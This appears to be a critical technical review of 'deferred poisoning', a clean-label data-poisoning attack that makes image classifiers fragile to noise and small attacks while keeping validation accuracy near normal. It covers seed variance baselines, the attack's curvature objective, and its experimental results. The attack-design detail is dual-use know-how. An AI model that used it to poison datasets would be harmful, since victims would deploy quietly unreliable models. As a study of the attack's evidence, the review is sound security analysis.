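The ResNet-50 networks varied more than 20 times as much under pixelation as on clean pictures. The more robust BiT networks varied most under changes of contrast, so neither scale nor extra data removed the problem. The amount of variation also depends on the combination of model and corruption, which makes it hard to reuse a figure from another experiment.

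D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under any of the corruptions, so a developer couldn't have used validation scores to pick out the robust networks. Accuracy under one corruption also didn't clearly predict accuracy under another.

They found the same pattern in medicine. Ten networks for diagnosing diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina differed only in their random starting values for the final stage of training. Their performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the small sample does not seem to explain all of the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the networks also gave similarly reliable confidence estimates for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of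 their estimates differed clearly for the new camera.

Newer measurements are scarce. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) proposes a training method for corruption robustness and lists results for eight seeds of an 18-layer ResNet. Clean accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5% (standard deviation 0.14 points), and average accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% (standard deviation 1.0 points). The 3.4-point gap between the best and worst seeds on ImageNet-C is larger than the method's average gain of 2.5 points over the ordinary network, although the paper calls the variation minimal.

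Robustness to deliberately chosen perturbations can vary far more between training seeds. Certified robustness rests on proofs that no perturbation within a given size limit changes the model's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that it had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds, with a gap of 83% between the highest and lowest. It contrasts this with an earlier study of 50 ResNet-50 networks, whose clean ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1%. A poor certificate on a single poisoned model is therefore very weak evidence that poisoning reduced its robustness.

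### What changes the baseline without an attacker

Changing only the seed is the smallest change to training, and changing the network's design can matter more. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121, in which each layer passes its output to many later ones. DenseNet-121 had a slightly higher clean error (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower relative mCE (93% against 105%). Size also helped. In ResNeXt, another design, going from 50 to 101 layers lowered the relative mCE from 89% to 80%.

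A new design may also improve one kind of robustness while weakening another. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* proposes a network that processes only selected patches of a picture. At severity 5, the network beat DeiT-S by 8 points under JPEG compression but trailed it by 5 points under defocus blur. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 84 CLIP models in which the design of the image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

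Pre-training, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, makes an even bigger difference, at least when combined with a larger model. D'Amour and colleagues reported that ResNet-50 lost 66.8 points of accuracy under the strongest change of contrast (75.9% to 9.1%), while the larger, pre-trained BiT lost 40.0. The gap between their losses was about 27 points for contrast, 31 for motion blur and 25 for pixelation, but only 1 for brightness. A clean ResNet-50 would look badly poisoned if BiT were the reference model.

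Augmentation, which alters training pictures to add variety, also changes the baseline. Adding pictures repainted in various artistic styles to a ResNet-50's training data lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests. Training on the test's own distortions has a much larger effect. Li and colleagues did this to check that their distorted pictures were still recognisable, and raised one network's accuracy on the tile mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6%. Its clean accuracy only fell from 99.8% to 99.2%, so the two versions would have been hard to tell apart by validation score. Such gains may be narrow, since *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) cites evidence that augmentation can overfit to particular corruption types.

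Training can also make a network more robust to natural disturbances without making it reliably robust to evasion attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with a defence against evasion attacks. Other researchers had already broken the defence, but it still reduced the network's flip probability under small natural disturbances by 41%.

Operators can also change a model's robustness after training. One way to speed up a vision transformer is to merge or drop similar patches inside the network. Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, found that the usual method barely affects DeiT-S on clean pictures but reduces its accuracy on corrupted ones, and that this loss grows as the operator removes more patches. With 26% of the computation saved, the loss at severity 5 was about 1.4 points. This loss is small, but it resembles hidden fragility because it barely shows on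 clean pictures. Cha and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by removing the patches in later layers.

Test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives, has a much larger effect in the other direction. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, one such method raised accuracy at severity 5 from 56.5% to 81.4%. Comparing a suspect model with a reference model is fair only if both run with the same settings.

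### How large an excess loss has to be

Suppose now that the reference model matches the suspect model in all these respects, so that only the seed differs. Call the excess loss the number of points by which the suspect's loss of accuracy exceeds the reference's. Let s be the standard deviation of the loss between seeds. Clean accuracy hardly varies, so s is close to the standard deviation of accuracy on the corrupted pictures. Each of the two models brings its own random variation, so without any poisoning the excess loss has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

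√(s² + s²) = √2 · s.

If the variation follows a bell curve, an excess loss above two of these standard deviations occurs by chance in about 2% of comparisons. A tester who tries 15 independent corruptions therefore has a 29% chance of at least one such false alarm. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations, or about 4.2 · s, lowers that chance to 2%.

For ResNet-50 at severity 5, this stricter threshold is 1.3 points for brightness, 3.0 for motion blur, 3.4 for contrast and 10.2 for pixelation. With BiT, it reaches 8.1 points for contrast. The eight seeds in *Suppress and Diversify* give a threshold of 4.2 points for an average over ImageNet-C. So if nobody has measured the spread for the model and corruption in question, an excess loss of less than about 10 points from a single pair of models is hard to tell from ordinary variation.

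Even that figure is approximate. Seven of the eight seeds gave results between 34.2% and 35.8%, and the eighth gave 37.6%, so extreme results may be more common than a bell curve predicts. The choice of test pictures adds a further error of up to 1.6 points when accuracy is measured on 1,000 pictures.

Training k reference models instead of one reduces the standard deviation of the excess loss to s · √(1 + 1/k). With ten models, this lowers the pixelation threshold from 10.2 to 7.5 points. The tester can also measure s directly, which is the larger benefit, though an estimate from ten models is still uncertain by about a quarter.

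In the test by He and colleagues, the poisoned network's excess loss was 21 points under Gaussian noise and 10 under Poisson noise. The Gaussian figure is about twice the highest of these thresholds, so differences between seeds are unlikely to explain it. The Poisson figure is about equal to that threshold. Both comparisons are rough, because D'Amour and colleagues' table covers neither random noise nor JPEG compression, and their networks and images were much larger than those in the poisoning experiment.

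## How deferred poisoning makes a model oversensitive

He and colleagues attribute the poisoned network's excess loss under noise to high input curvature. Deferred poisoning is meant to keep the loss low at each picture but make it rise sharply for slightly altered versions of it, which ordinary validation doesn't test. Their theory mainly concerns deliberately chosen perturbations and needs an extra step to cover random noise.

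### What the attacker controls

The attacker can read and alter the whole training set but doesn't know the design, parameters or outputs of the victim's model, and doesn't interfere with its training. Every picture keeps its correct label, and no pixel value changes by more than a small limit such as 3/255, so the data would look normal to someone who inspected it.

The 2026 version of the paper places the attack in machine learning as a service, where a customer pays an outside firm to train a model. This setting fits the assumptions poorly, since a dishonest firm could make the model fragile directly, without disguising anything in the data. The assumptions better fit a supplier who sells a dataset and never sees the model the buyer trains on it.

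The attacker doesn't know the victim's model and so has to prepare the pictures with a substitute, called a surrogate. He et al. used a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet.

### The objective and its two stages

Let x be an original training picture, x̂ its altered version, y the label and θ the surrogate's parameters. The attacker looks for the θ and x̂ that minimise

L(f_θ(x), y) + L(f_θ(x̂), y) − tr(HᵀH),

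where H is the Hessian of the loss at x̂.

The first term keeps the surrogate accurate on untampered pictures. It doesn't contain x̂, so it affects the poison only through the surrogate. The second term keeps the loss low on the altered pictures, so the victim's training runs normally. He et al. note that earlier poisoning methods typically raise this loss and so damage validation accuracy. The third term is the sum of the squared curvatures, and subtracting it rewards the attacker for making the loss bend sharply.

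The attacker alternates between two stages. In the first, the attacker keeps the pictures fixed and trains the surrogate on both versions of each one. In the second, the attacker keeps the surrogate fixed and adjusts the alterations, within the budget, to lower the loss at x̂ and raise the curvature there. The victim receives only the altered pictures.

These stages don't quite carry out the stated objective. The first stage leaves out the curvature term, so nothing directly trains the surrogate to have a sharply curved loss. He and colleagues expect the next round of training, on the altered pictures, to produce that high curvature, but they don't derive this. The victim's training has no curvature term either.

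### From curvature to a rise in loss

The case for the curvature term starts from two bounds on the loss. For a small disturbance δ of a picture x, with gradient g,

gᵀδ + ½λ_min‖δ‖² ≤ L(x + δ) − L(x) ≤ gᵀδ + ½λ_max‖δ‖².

Here λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest curvatures. He and colleagues write them as singular values of H, which are the same numbers when the loss is convex. They assume the loss is strictly convex near x, so it bends upwards in every direction. The bounds also require the curvature to stay between λ_min and λ_max throughout the neighbourhood.

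He et al. reason that a wider gap between λ_min and λ_max lets the loss vary more, which makes a damaging perturbation easier to find. A larger λ_max raises the upper bound on the loss, but not necessarily the loss itself. If the loss is exactly quadratic, however, a step in the most curved direction reaches the bound, so an attacker can exploit the larger λ_max.

He and colleagues found λ_max awkward to optimise directly, so they raised a quantity that bounds it from below:

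λ_max ≥ √(tr(HᵀH)/n).

This follows because the trace is the sum of the squares of n curvatures, and none of those squares is larger than λ_max². The bound is loose, since for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, λ_max could be up to 55 times as large as the bound guarantees.

### The Hessian-vector shortcut

The full Hessian of a CIFAR-10 picture has over nine million entries. The shortcut replaces it with the product Hv, the rate at which the gradient changes as the picture moves in the direction of a length-1 vector v. Computing Hv takes about as long as computing one gradient (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*). Since ‖Hv‖² can never exceed tr(HᵀH), He and colleagues raise ‖Hv‖² instead, which cuts the computing time about a thousandfold. This saving is plausible because building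 the full matrix takes one such product for each of the 3,072 inputs.

He and colleagues call ‖Hv‖² a tight lower bound on tr(HᵀH), but how tight it is depends on v. If v is random, ‖Hv‖² averages tr(HᵀH)/n, about a three-thousandth of the trace. Because this average is proportional to the trace, raising ‖Hv‖² over many random draws should raise the trace too, but a single draw is unreliable.

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues started from the same trace but aimed to lower it, to make networks more robust. They chose v from the signs of the gradient because the gradient tends to point in a strongly curved direction. In their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

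The shortcut seems to weaken the attack only slightly. In the 2024 preprint, He and colleagues compared it with the exact trace on three networks and two datasets. In all six comparisons, the exact trace made the model slightly more fragile but also less accurate on clean pictures, and therefore easier to notice. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the exact trace gave 72% clean accuracy and a DeepFool-based ρ̂ of 0.30%, while the shortcut gave 75% and 0.32%. Altering all of CIFAR-10 with the shortcut took about four hours.

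### Curvature in a ReLU network

The strict convexity assumption fails for the networks in these experiments. VGG16 and the others are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Between the kinks that this creates, the network is linear. Its c class scores are z = Jx + b, where J is a c × n matrix of the scores' derivatives and b is a constant vector. The softmax function turns the scores into class probabilities p, and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Differentiating the loss once gives

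g = Jᵀ(p − e_y),

where e_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. J is constant within a linear region, so the second differentiation affects only p. The derivative of pᵢ with respect to score zⱼ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if i = j and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. Hence

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

Singla and colleagues derived this formula, and *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) contains the same result. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), Yao, Gholami and colleagues proved that, except at the kinks, such a Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and a rank of at most c. The rank is in fact at most c − 1, because adding the same number to every score leaves p unchanged, so the middle matrix maps that change to zero.

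The formula also shows where curvature comes from. In a direction v of length 1, the curvature is

vᵀHv = Σᵢ pᵢ(Jv)ᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢ(Jv)ᵢ)².

This curvature is the variance of the rates at which the class scores change along v, with each class weighted by its probability. It is large when the scores change at very different rates and the probability is spread across classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability.

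With ten classes, the loss curves in at most 9 of the 3,072 directions and has zero curvature in the rest. So λ_min is zero in both the reference model and the poisoned one, and the loss is not strictly convex in either. The paper calls its method "Hessian singularization" and aims for a large ratio of λ_max to λ_min, but the Hessian is already singular before poisoning. The poison can only change the few nonzero curvatures, by making the class scores steeper or the predictions less certain.

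The upper bound on the loss doesn't need strict convexity, so it still holds inside a linear region if λ_max is the largest curvature there. The low rank also lets the trace determine λ_max more precisely. At most nine curvatures contribute to the trace, so λ_max lies between √(tr(HᵀH)/9) and √tr(HᵀH). For CIFAR-10, this fixes λ_max to within a factor of 3 instead of 55.

Random noise raises the loss in proportion to tr(H), not tr(HᵀH). Since none of the curvatures here is negative, tr(H) is at least √tr(HᵀH), so a poisoner who raises tr(HᵀH) enough must also raise tr(H). But noise exploits curvature inefficiently. A chosen perturbation of the same length can have a curvature term at least 3,072/9, or about 341, times as large.

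He et al. added 1,000 samples of Gaussian noise to one picture and measured how much each changed the loss. Most changes were between 0 and 2 for the reference model, while those for the poisoned model ranged from 0 to 8. This is direct evidence that the poisoned model is more sensitive to random noise, but only for a single picture. Their tables report accuracy and ρ̂ but not the curvature of the finished models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from curvature.

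Much of it could come from the kinks, which the exact product Hv misses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the gradients at two nearby points, which also captures changes in J between them.

### What curvature implies about the margin

The link to the margin is easiest to see with two classes. Let s be the lead of the correct class's score over the other, and let a be the slope of that lead, meaning the length of its gradient. If the network stays linear as far as the boundary, then

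margin r = s/a, and λ_max = p_y(1 − p_y)a².

The table starts from a picture that the model classifies with 99% certainty and changes one thing at a time.

| Two-class example | Certainty | Slope a | λ_max | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99% | 46 | 21 | 0.10 |
| Steeper scores, same certainty | 99% | 92 | 84 | 0.05 |
| Less certainty, same slope | 90% | 46 | 190 | 0.05 |
| All scores halved | 91% | 23 | 44 | 0.10 |
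| All scores doubled | 99.99% | 92 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Steeper scores and lower certainty each raise the curvature and halve the margin. Rescaling all the scores, however, changes the curvature but not the margin. Halving the scores doubles the curvature, and doubling them removes nearly all of it. A poison that only made the victim less confident could therefore raise tr(HᵀH) without making any picture easier to misclassify.

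There is a limit to this freedom. Substituting a = s/r gives λ_max = p_y(1 − p_y)s²/r², and p_y(1 − p_y)s² is never more than about 0.44. So for any correctly classified picture,

r ≤ 0.66/√λ_max.

At a curvature of 100, the margin can't exceed 0.066. With ten classes, a similar argument gives a looser limit of about 2.2/√λ_max. High enough curvature therefore forces a small margin, which supports deferred poisoning better than the bounds that He and colleagues started from. But a model with almost no curvature at a picture can still have a very small margin there.

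Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues linked curvature to the margin in another way. They treated the loss as quadratic and asked how far a picture must move before the loss reaches the level at which the label changes. If G is the required rise in loss and the gradient points in the most curved direction, the distance is

r = (‖g‖/λ_max) · (√(1 + 2λ_max G/‖g‖²) − 1).

If G and ‖g‖ are fixed, higher curvature always gives a smaller margin. But in a ReLU network, J and p determine both the gradient and the curvature, so an attacker can't freely change one while keeping the other fixed. The quadratic approximation can also be poor. At the starting point in the table, it gives a margin of 0.23 instead of 0.10 because the curvature rises from 21 at the picture to 529 at the decision boundary.

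Curvature at the training pictures is especially misleading, because training makes the model certain about them. Yao and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network to 100% accuracy on its training pictures, using eight batch sizes (the number of pictures processed before each parameter update). Depending on the batch size, the largest curvature averaged 1.4 to 5.2 on training pictures and 100 to 240 on test pictures. A victim who trains long enough may therefore flatten the loss at the pictures where the attacker raised its curvature. The poison does lasting harm only if it leaves the model's scores steep or its decision boundaries close to the pictures.

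The second stage of the attack is poorly suited to finding steep scores. The attacker adjusts each picture by following the gradient of the curvature term, but J is constant within a linear region, so that gradient reflects only changes in certainty. With two classes and a correctly classified picture, following it moves the picture towards the boundary, as an evasion attack does. Adversarial training also moves pictures towards the boundary and keeps their correct labels, yet it makes models more robust. One difference is that adversarial training updates its perturbations as the model changes, while the victim trains on a fixed set of altered pictures. The local theory therefore doesn't explain why fitting those pictures should make the victim's scores steeper.

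### Does changing the curvature change robustness?

The best evidence that high curvature makes a model oversensitive comes from experiments that reduced curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for 20 more passes through the data with a penalty on curvature, using no attacked images. As the curvature fell, the network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 rose from 0% to 36.3%, while its clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. Adversarial training also reduced curvature and reached 43.7% under the same attack.

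Yao and colleagues compared untampered networks that differed only in batch size and concluded that robustness does not directly correlate with input curvature. On test pictures, the network trained with batches of 512 had a smaller gradient than the one trained with batches of 32 and less than half its curvature (100 against 235). But under FGSM at about 2.6/255, it kept only 25% accuracy, while the other kept 43%.

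Differences in confidence could explain this result, since the scaling example shows that curvature can fall without the margin growing. FGSM is unreliable at high curvature, so it may also have made the more curved network look more robust than it was, though Yao and colleagues saw no difference when they used ten steps.

Both studies concern deliberately chosen perturbations. Together they suggest that a large, deliberate change in curvature can alter a model's robustness, but that curvature is a poor measure for comparing the robustness of two trained models. Changing the curvature is also harder with deferred poisoning than with the penalty, because poisoning works only through the data.

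### Why an unseen model might inherit the curvature

Curvature depends on both the model and the picture, and the objective uses the surrogate's Hessian. The victim receives only the pictures and labels, and may train a different network from scratch. He and colleagues report that pictures prepared with VGG16 also reduced the robustness of two ResNets and a DenseNet, but don't explain why. All four are convolutional networks that use ReLUs, so they may learn similar features from the same pictures. A vision transformer would be a more demanding test of transfer.

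Some pictures do seem to produce high curvature in the networks that learn them. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) reports high curvature around training pictures that are mislabelled, unusual or in conflict with others. When corrupted samples were added to the training data, the network memorised them with high curvature. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) likewise describes low-curvature pictures as typical of their class and high-curvature ones as rare or difficult. A poison might work by making ordinary pictures hard to learn in this way, but deferred poisoning would have to do so while keeping the correct labels and changing the pictures very little, and it has to affect new pictures too.

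Xue, Li and colleagues (2024) provide closer evidence in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*. They tried to pass on robustness through distilled datasets, which are small sets of synthetic pictures that replace a much larger collection. They trained a network with a penalty on curvature, used it to generate the pictures, and then trained a new network on them. For ten easy ImageNet classes with 50 synthetic pictures each, the penalty raised the new network's accuracy under a strong set of attacks at 1/255 from 12.9% to 42.5%. Clean accuracy barely changed (80.2% to 80.9%).

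So a training set can pass on robustness to chosen perturbations, and perhaps fragility too. But Xue and colleagues could design whole pictures, while a deferred poisoner can only shift each pixel slightly. Their data also came with soft labels, which give a probability for every class and may pass on the first network's behaviour directly. In the main experiments both networks had the same design, so the result is weak evidence about victims whose design the attacker doesn't know.

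The victim might also become fragile for a reason unrelated to curvature. The second term of the objective rewards alterations that make the pictures easier to fit, and a network could learn to rely on these faint alterations, which a small attack can disturb. Error-minimising noise, an older poisoning method, also lowers the loss on altered pictures but has no curvature term. He et al. tested it on CIFAR-10 with the same budget of 3/255. VGG16 kept 62% accuracy under FGSM at 1/255, close to the reference model's 65%, whereas deferred poisoning left it with 14%. The two methods differ in other ways too, but this suggests that easier pictures alone don't cause the fragility and that the curvature term contributes to it.

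## What the deferred poisoning experiments show

He et al. compared poisoned networks with reference networks of the same design, under random noise and under evasion attacks. When they poisoned the whole training set, the poisoned network lost more accuracy than the reference network in every comparison. This is fairly strong evidence that the poison makes networks fragile. The evidence that the fragility is hidden is weaker, because the poisoned networks they tested in noise had also lost accuracy on clean pictures.

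The experiments used CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. The networks were VGG16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with DenseNet-121 replacing VGG16 on TinyImageNet. Unless noted below, the poison changed every training picture by at most 3/255. He and colleagues did not run every test on every dataset.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under random noise | tested | not tested | not tested |
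| Accuracy under attacks at 1/255 | tested | tested | not tested |
| Smallest successful perturbation (ρ̂) | tested | tested | tested |
| Clean accuracy lost to poisoning (points) | 5 to 14 | 4 to 7 | 0 to 1 |

### Accuracy under random noise

He and colleagues added four kinds of random noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures: Gaussian noise, Poisson noise, speckle noise, which varies with the local brightness of the picture, and Rayleigh noise, which they say can imitate the scattering of light in the atmosphere. The numbers in brackets in the table are the points each network lost from its own clean accuracy.

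| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Gaussian | Poisson | Speckle | Rayleigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, reference | 89 | 80 (−9) | 71 (−18) | 72 (−17) | 82 (−7) |
| VGG16, poisoned | 75 | 45 (−30) | 47 (−28) | 48 (−27) | 44 (−31) |
| ResNet-18, reference | 81 | 60 (−21) | 63 (−18) | 62 (−19) | 66 (−15) |
| ResNet-18, poisoned | 76 | 41 (−35) | 49 (−27) | 41 (−35) | 43 (−33) |
| ResNet-50, reference | 78 | 63 (−15) | 61 (−17) | 65 (−13) | 68 (−10) |
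| ResNet-50, poisoned | 73 | 37 (−36) | 50 (−23) | 38 (−35) | 42 (−31) |

The excess loss averages 16 points over the twelve comparisons. It ranges from 14 to 21 points under Gaussian noise, 6 to 10 under Poisson noise, 10 to 22 under speckle noise and 18 to 24 under Rayleigh noise. The seed experiments on ImageNet suggested that an excess loss below about 10 points, measured on a single pair of networks, is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Eight of the twelve results are clearly above that level. The three Poisson results are not, though they are also positive.

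These twelve results are weaker evidence than twelve separate experiments would be, because they appear to come from only six trained networks. If a reference network happened to be unusually robust, it would affect all four comparisons for its design.

The poisoned networks' lower clean accuracy doesn't seem to account for all the accuracy they lose to noise. The reference ResNet-50 and the poisoned ResNet-18 have almost the same clean accuracy (78% and 76%), but the reference ResNet-50 lost 10 to 17 points to noise and the poisoned ResNet-18 lost 27 to 35. This comparison is rough because the two designs differ, and judging by the table, clean ResNet-18s may be more sensitive to noise than clean ResNet-50s. But the design doesn't seem to account for the whole loss either, since the reference ResNet-18 lost only 15 to 21 points.

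Gaussian noise lowered the reference VGG16's accuracy by 9 points, nearly doubling its error rate from 11% to 20%, although He and colleagues describe the network as "virtually unaffected." The same kind of noise lowered the reference ResNet-18's accuracy by 21 points. Noise that does this much harm to ordinary networks isn't slight, and the experiment doesn't show how the poisoned networks would perform under the faint grain of a good camera.

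The Rayleigh results show the largest excess losses but are also the hardest to interpret. Rayleigh noise is never negative, so adding it to a picture makes the picture brighter as well as grainier, unless the experimenter first subtracts the noise's average. In their paper, He and colleagues don't say whether they did this, so the change in brightness could have caused part of the loss.

### Accuracy under mild attacks

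The evidence on deliberately chosen perturbations is more extensive. He et al. attacked the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks with FGSM, PGD and CW at a budget of 1/255. CW, the Carlini-Wagner attack, searches for a small change that gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one. Each cell of the table gives the reference network's accuracy, followed by the poisoned network's.

| Accuracy (%), reference / poisoned | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
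|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89 / 75 | 65 / 14 | 71 / 21 | 66 / 14 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81 / 76 | 60 / 24 | 65 / 32 | 60 / 23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 78 / 73 | 58 / 29 | 63 / 37 | 59 / 29 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95 / 88 | 84 / 45 | 88 / 53 | 84 / 43 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94 / 89 | 79 / 54 | 83 / 61 | 79 / 51 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 92 / 88 | 76 / 47 | 81 / 55 | 75 / 44 |

The excess loss is between 17 and 38 points, which is larger on average than under noise. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned VGG16's accuracy was close to chance under FGSM and CW, although neither attack changed any pixel value by more than one step.

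The PGD settings seem to have been poor, so better attacks would probably narrow the gap, but only much better ones would close it. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the excess loss under FGSM would vanish only if a stronger attack cut the reference network's accuracy from 65% to 28% while leaving the poisoned network at 14%. If the stronger attack also cut the poisoned network's accuracy to zero, it would have to lower the reference network's to 14%.

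The DeepFool measurements also suggest a real difference in robustness. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the average size of the smallest successful perturbation fell from 1.19% of the picture's norm to 0.32%. Some of this fall could be an artefact of lower clean accuracy, if He and colleagues counted a misclassified picture as needing no perturbation. But the poisoned network classified 84% as many clean pictures correctly as the reference network did, so lower accuracy alone would have reduced the average by about 16%, and it fell by 73%.

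### Larger poison budgets

He and colleagues repeated the attacks with stronger poisons, which changed the training pictures by up to 5/255 or 8/255. The extra strength mostly made the poisoning easier to notice, rather than making the networks more fragile. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 11 to 22 points below the reference on CIFAR-10 and 18 to 21 points below it on SVHN.

The extra fragility was small or absent. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost to FGSM shrank from 61 points at a poison budget of 3/255 to 47 points at 8/255, partly because the network had less accuracy left to lose. ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was the main exception. The accuracy it lost to FGSM rose from 44 to 54 points when the budget went from 3/255 to 5/255, while its clean accuracy fell by only 2 more points. All six networks lost less accuracy to FGSM at 8/255 than at 5/255.

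The same experiments included error-minimising noise, the older poison that has no curvature term. At 3/255 it had almost no effect, but at 5/255 it made some networks fragile too. On CIFAR-10, it left ResNet-18 with 22% accuracy under CW, about the same as the 23% that deferred poisoning left at 3/255. However, error-minimising noise lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, while deferred poisoning lowered it by 5, so deferred poisoning hid the damage better in this comparison.

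He et al. reported no poison budget below 3/255. A budget of 1/255 or 2/255 might have left clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, but it might also have removed the fragility. The published results don't show whether either would have happened.

### Transfer to other networks

The ResNet and DenseNet results test transfer, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the VGG16 results do not, because the surrogate was also a VGG16.

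Under attack, the poison worked best on VGG16, the architecture used to generate it. The excess loss under FGSM on CIFAR-10 was 37 points for VGG16, 31 for ResNet-18 and 24 for ResNet-50. On SVHN, it was 32, 20 and 25 points, respectively. This pattern did not hold under noise, where the excess loss averaged over the four noise types was 16 points for VGG16, 14 for ResNet-18 and 18 for ResNet-50.

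So the attacker doesn't need to know which convolutional network the victim will train. But TinyImageNet is an easier test of transfer than it looks, because its pictures come from ImageNet, on which the surrogate was pretrained. An attacker who poisons a new collection of pictures wouldn't have that advantage.

### Is the validation accuracy normal?

He et al.'s statement that the poisoned and reference networks have almost the same clean accuracy is true on TinyImageNet, but poisoning more than doubled VGG16's error rate on both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

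They also argue that earlier poisons can be detected by a gap between training and validation accuracy, and that deferred poisoning leaves no obvious gap. Their tables include only validation accuracy. A network that fits nearly all its training pictures but scores 75% on validation pictures would have a wide gap, so the figures for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 give some reason to doubt the claim.

On TinyImageNet, where clean accuracy barely changed, all the evidence of fragility comes from attacks. The table again lists the reference network first. Accuracy and ρ̂ are both percentages, and a smaller ρ̂ means a more fragile network.

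| TinyImageNet, reference / poisoned | Clean accuracy | ρ̂ with FGSM | ρ̂ with PGD | ρ̂ with DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 74 / 73 | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.24 / 0.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 72 / 72 | 0.74 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.28 / 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 73 / 72 | 0.82 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.43 | 0.23 / 0.07 |

All nine comparisons show a loss of robustness, which makes them the paper's best evidence of hidden fragility, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the attack. The smallest successful perturbation shrank by about two thirds with DeepFool and by 12% to 16% with PGD. DeepFool measures a perturbation by its Euclidean length and PGD by the largest change in any one value, and the poison may have reduced the distance to the boundary more by the first measure than by the second. That can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM uses the same measure as PGD and its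 smallest successful perturbation shrank by 23% to 39%.

A coarse PGD search could also hide part of the difference. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the brightest value in a picture is close to 1, the PGD figures for ResNet-18 correspond to about 1.3/255 before poisoning and 1.1/255 after. A search that starts at 1/255 could not record anything much smaller. The paper doesn't report PGD's starting budget or step size.

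Whether these networks are also more sensitive to noise is unknown, but the flat-boundary formula gives a rough prediction. A TinyImageNet picture has 64 × 64 pixels with three color values each, or 12,288 values in all. If a typical value is about 0.5, the picture's length as a vector is about 55. ResNet-18's DeepFool figures then correspond to average margins of about 0.16 before poisoning and 0.05 after. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05, the formula predicts an error of about 0.1% at the first margin and 16% at the second. These predictions are only rough, because real margins vary from picture to picture and boundaries bend, but the difference is large enough that a noise test on TinyImageNet would probably have been worth running.

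He and colleagues therefore never show noise fragility in a network whose clean accuracy matches its reference. The closest cases are the two CIFAR-10 ResNets, whose clean accuracy was 5 points lower and whose excess loss under Gaussian noise was 14 and 21 points. This is still worrying, because a developer without a reference network might well accept a 5-point deficit, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that validation would look normal.

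### Poisoning part of the data

An attacker may control only some of the training images. In the 2024 preprint, He and colleagues poisoned different shares of CIFAR-10 and trained a VGG16 on each mixture. The version published in 2026 leaves this experiment out.

| Share of pictures poisoned | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 89 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 83 | 75 |
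| ρ̂ with FGSM (%) | 1.86 | 2.53 | 1.35 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| ρ̂ with PGD (%) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| ρ̂ with DeepFool (%) | 1.19 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Poisoning 20% of the pictures did no consistent harm, but at 40% all three attacks succeeded with smaller perturbations. DeepFool's perturbations were 39% smaller and those of the other two attacks were about a quarter smaller, while clean accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. At 60%, DeepFool's perturbations were 45% smaller and clean accuracy was 3 points lower. The 40% and 60% mixtures are the most convincing examples of hidden fragility on CIFAR-10, because few developers would worry about losing 2 or 3 points of accuracy.

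Poisoning the last fifth of the pictures lowered clean accuracy from 83% to 75%, a larger drop than poisoning the first four fifths had caused. Presumably even a modest number of untampered pictures helps the network classify clean ones. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may therefore do better by leaving part of the dataset alone.

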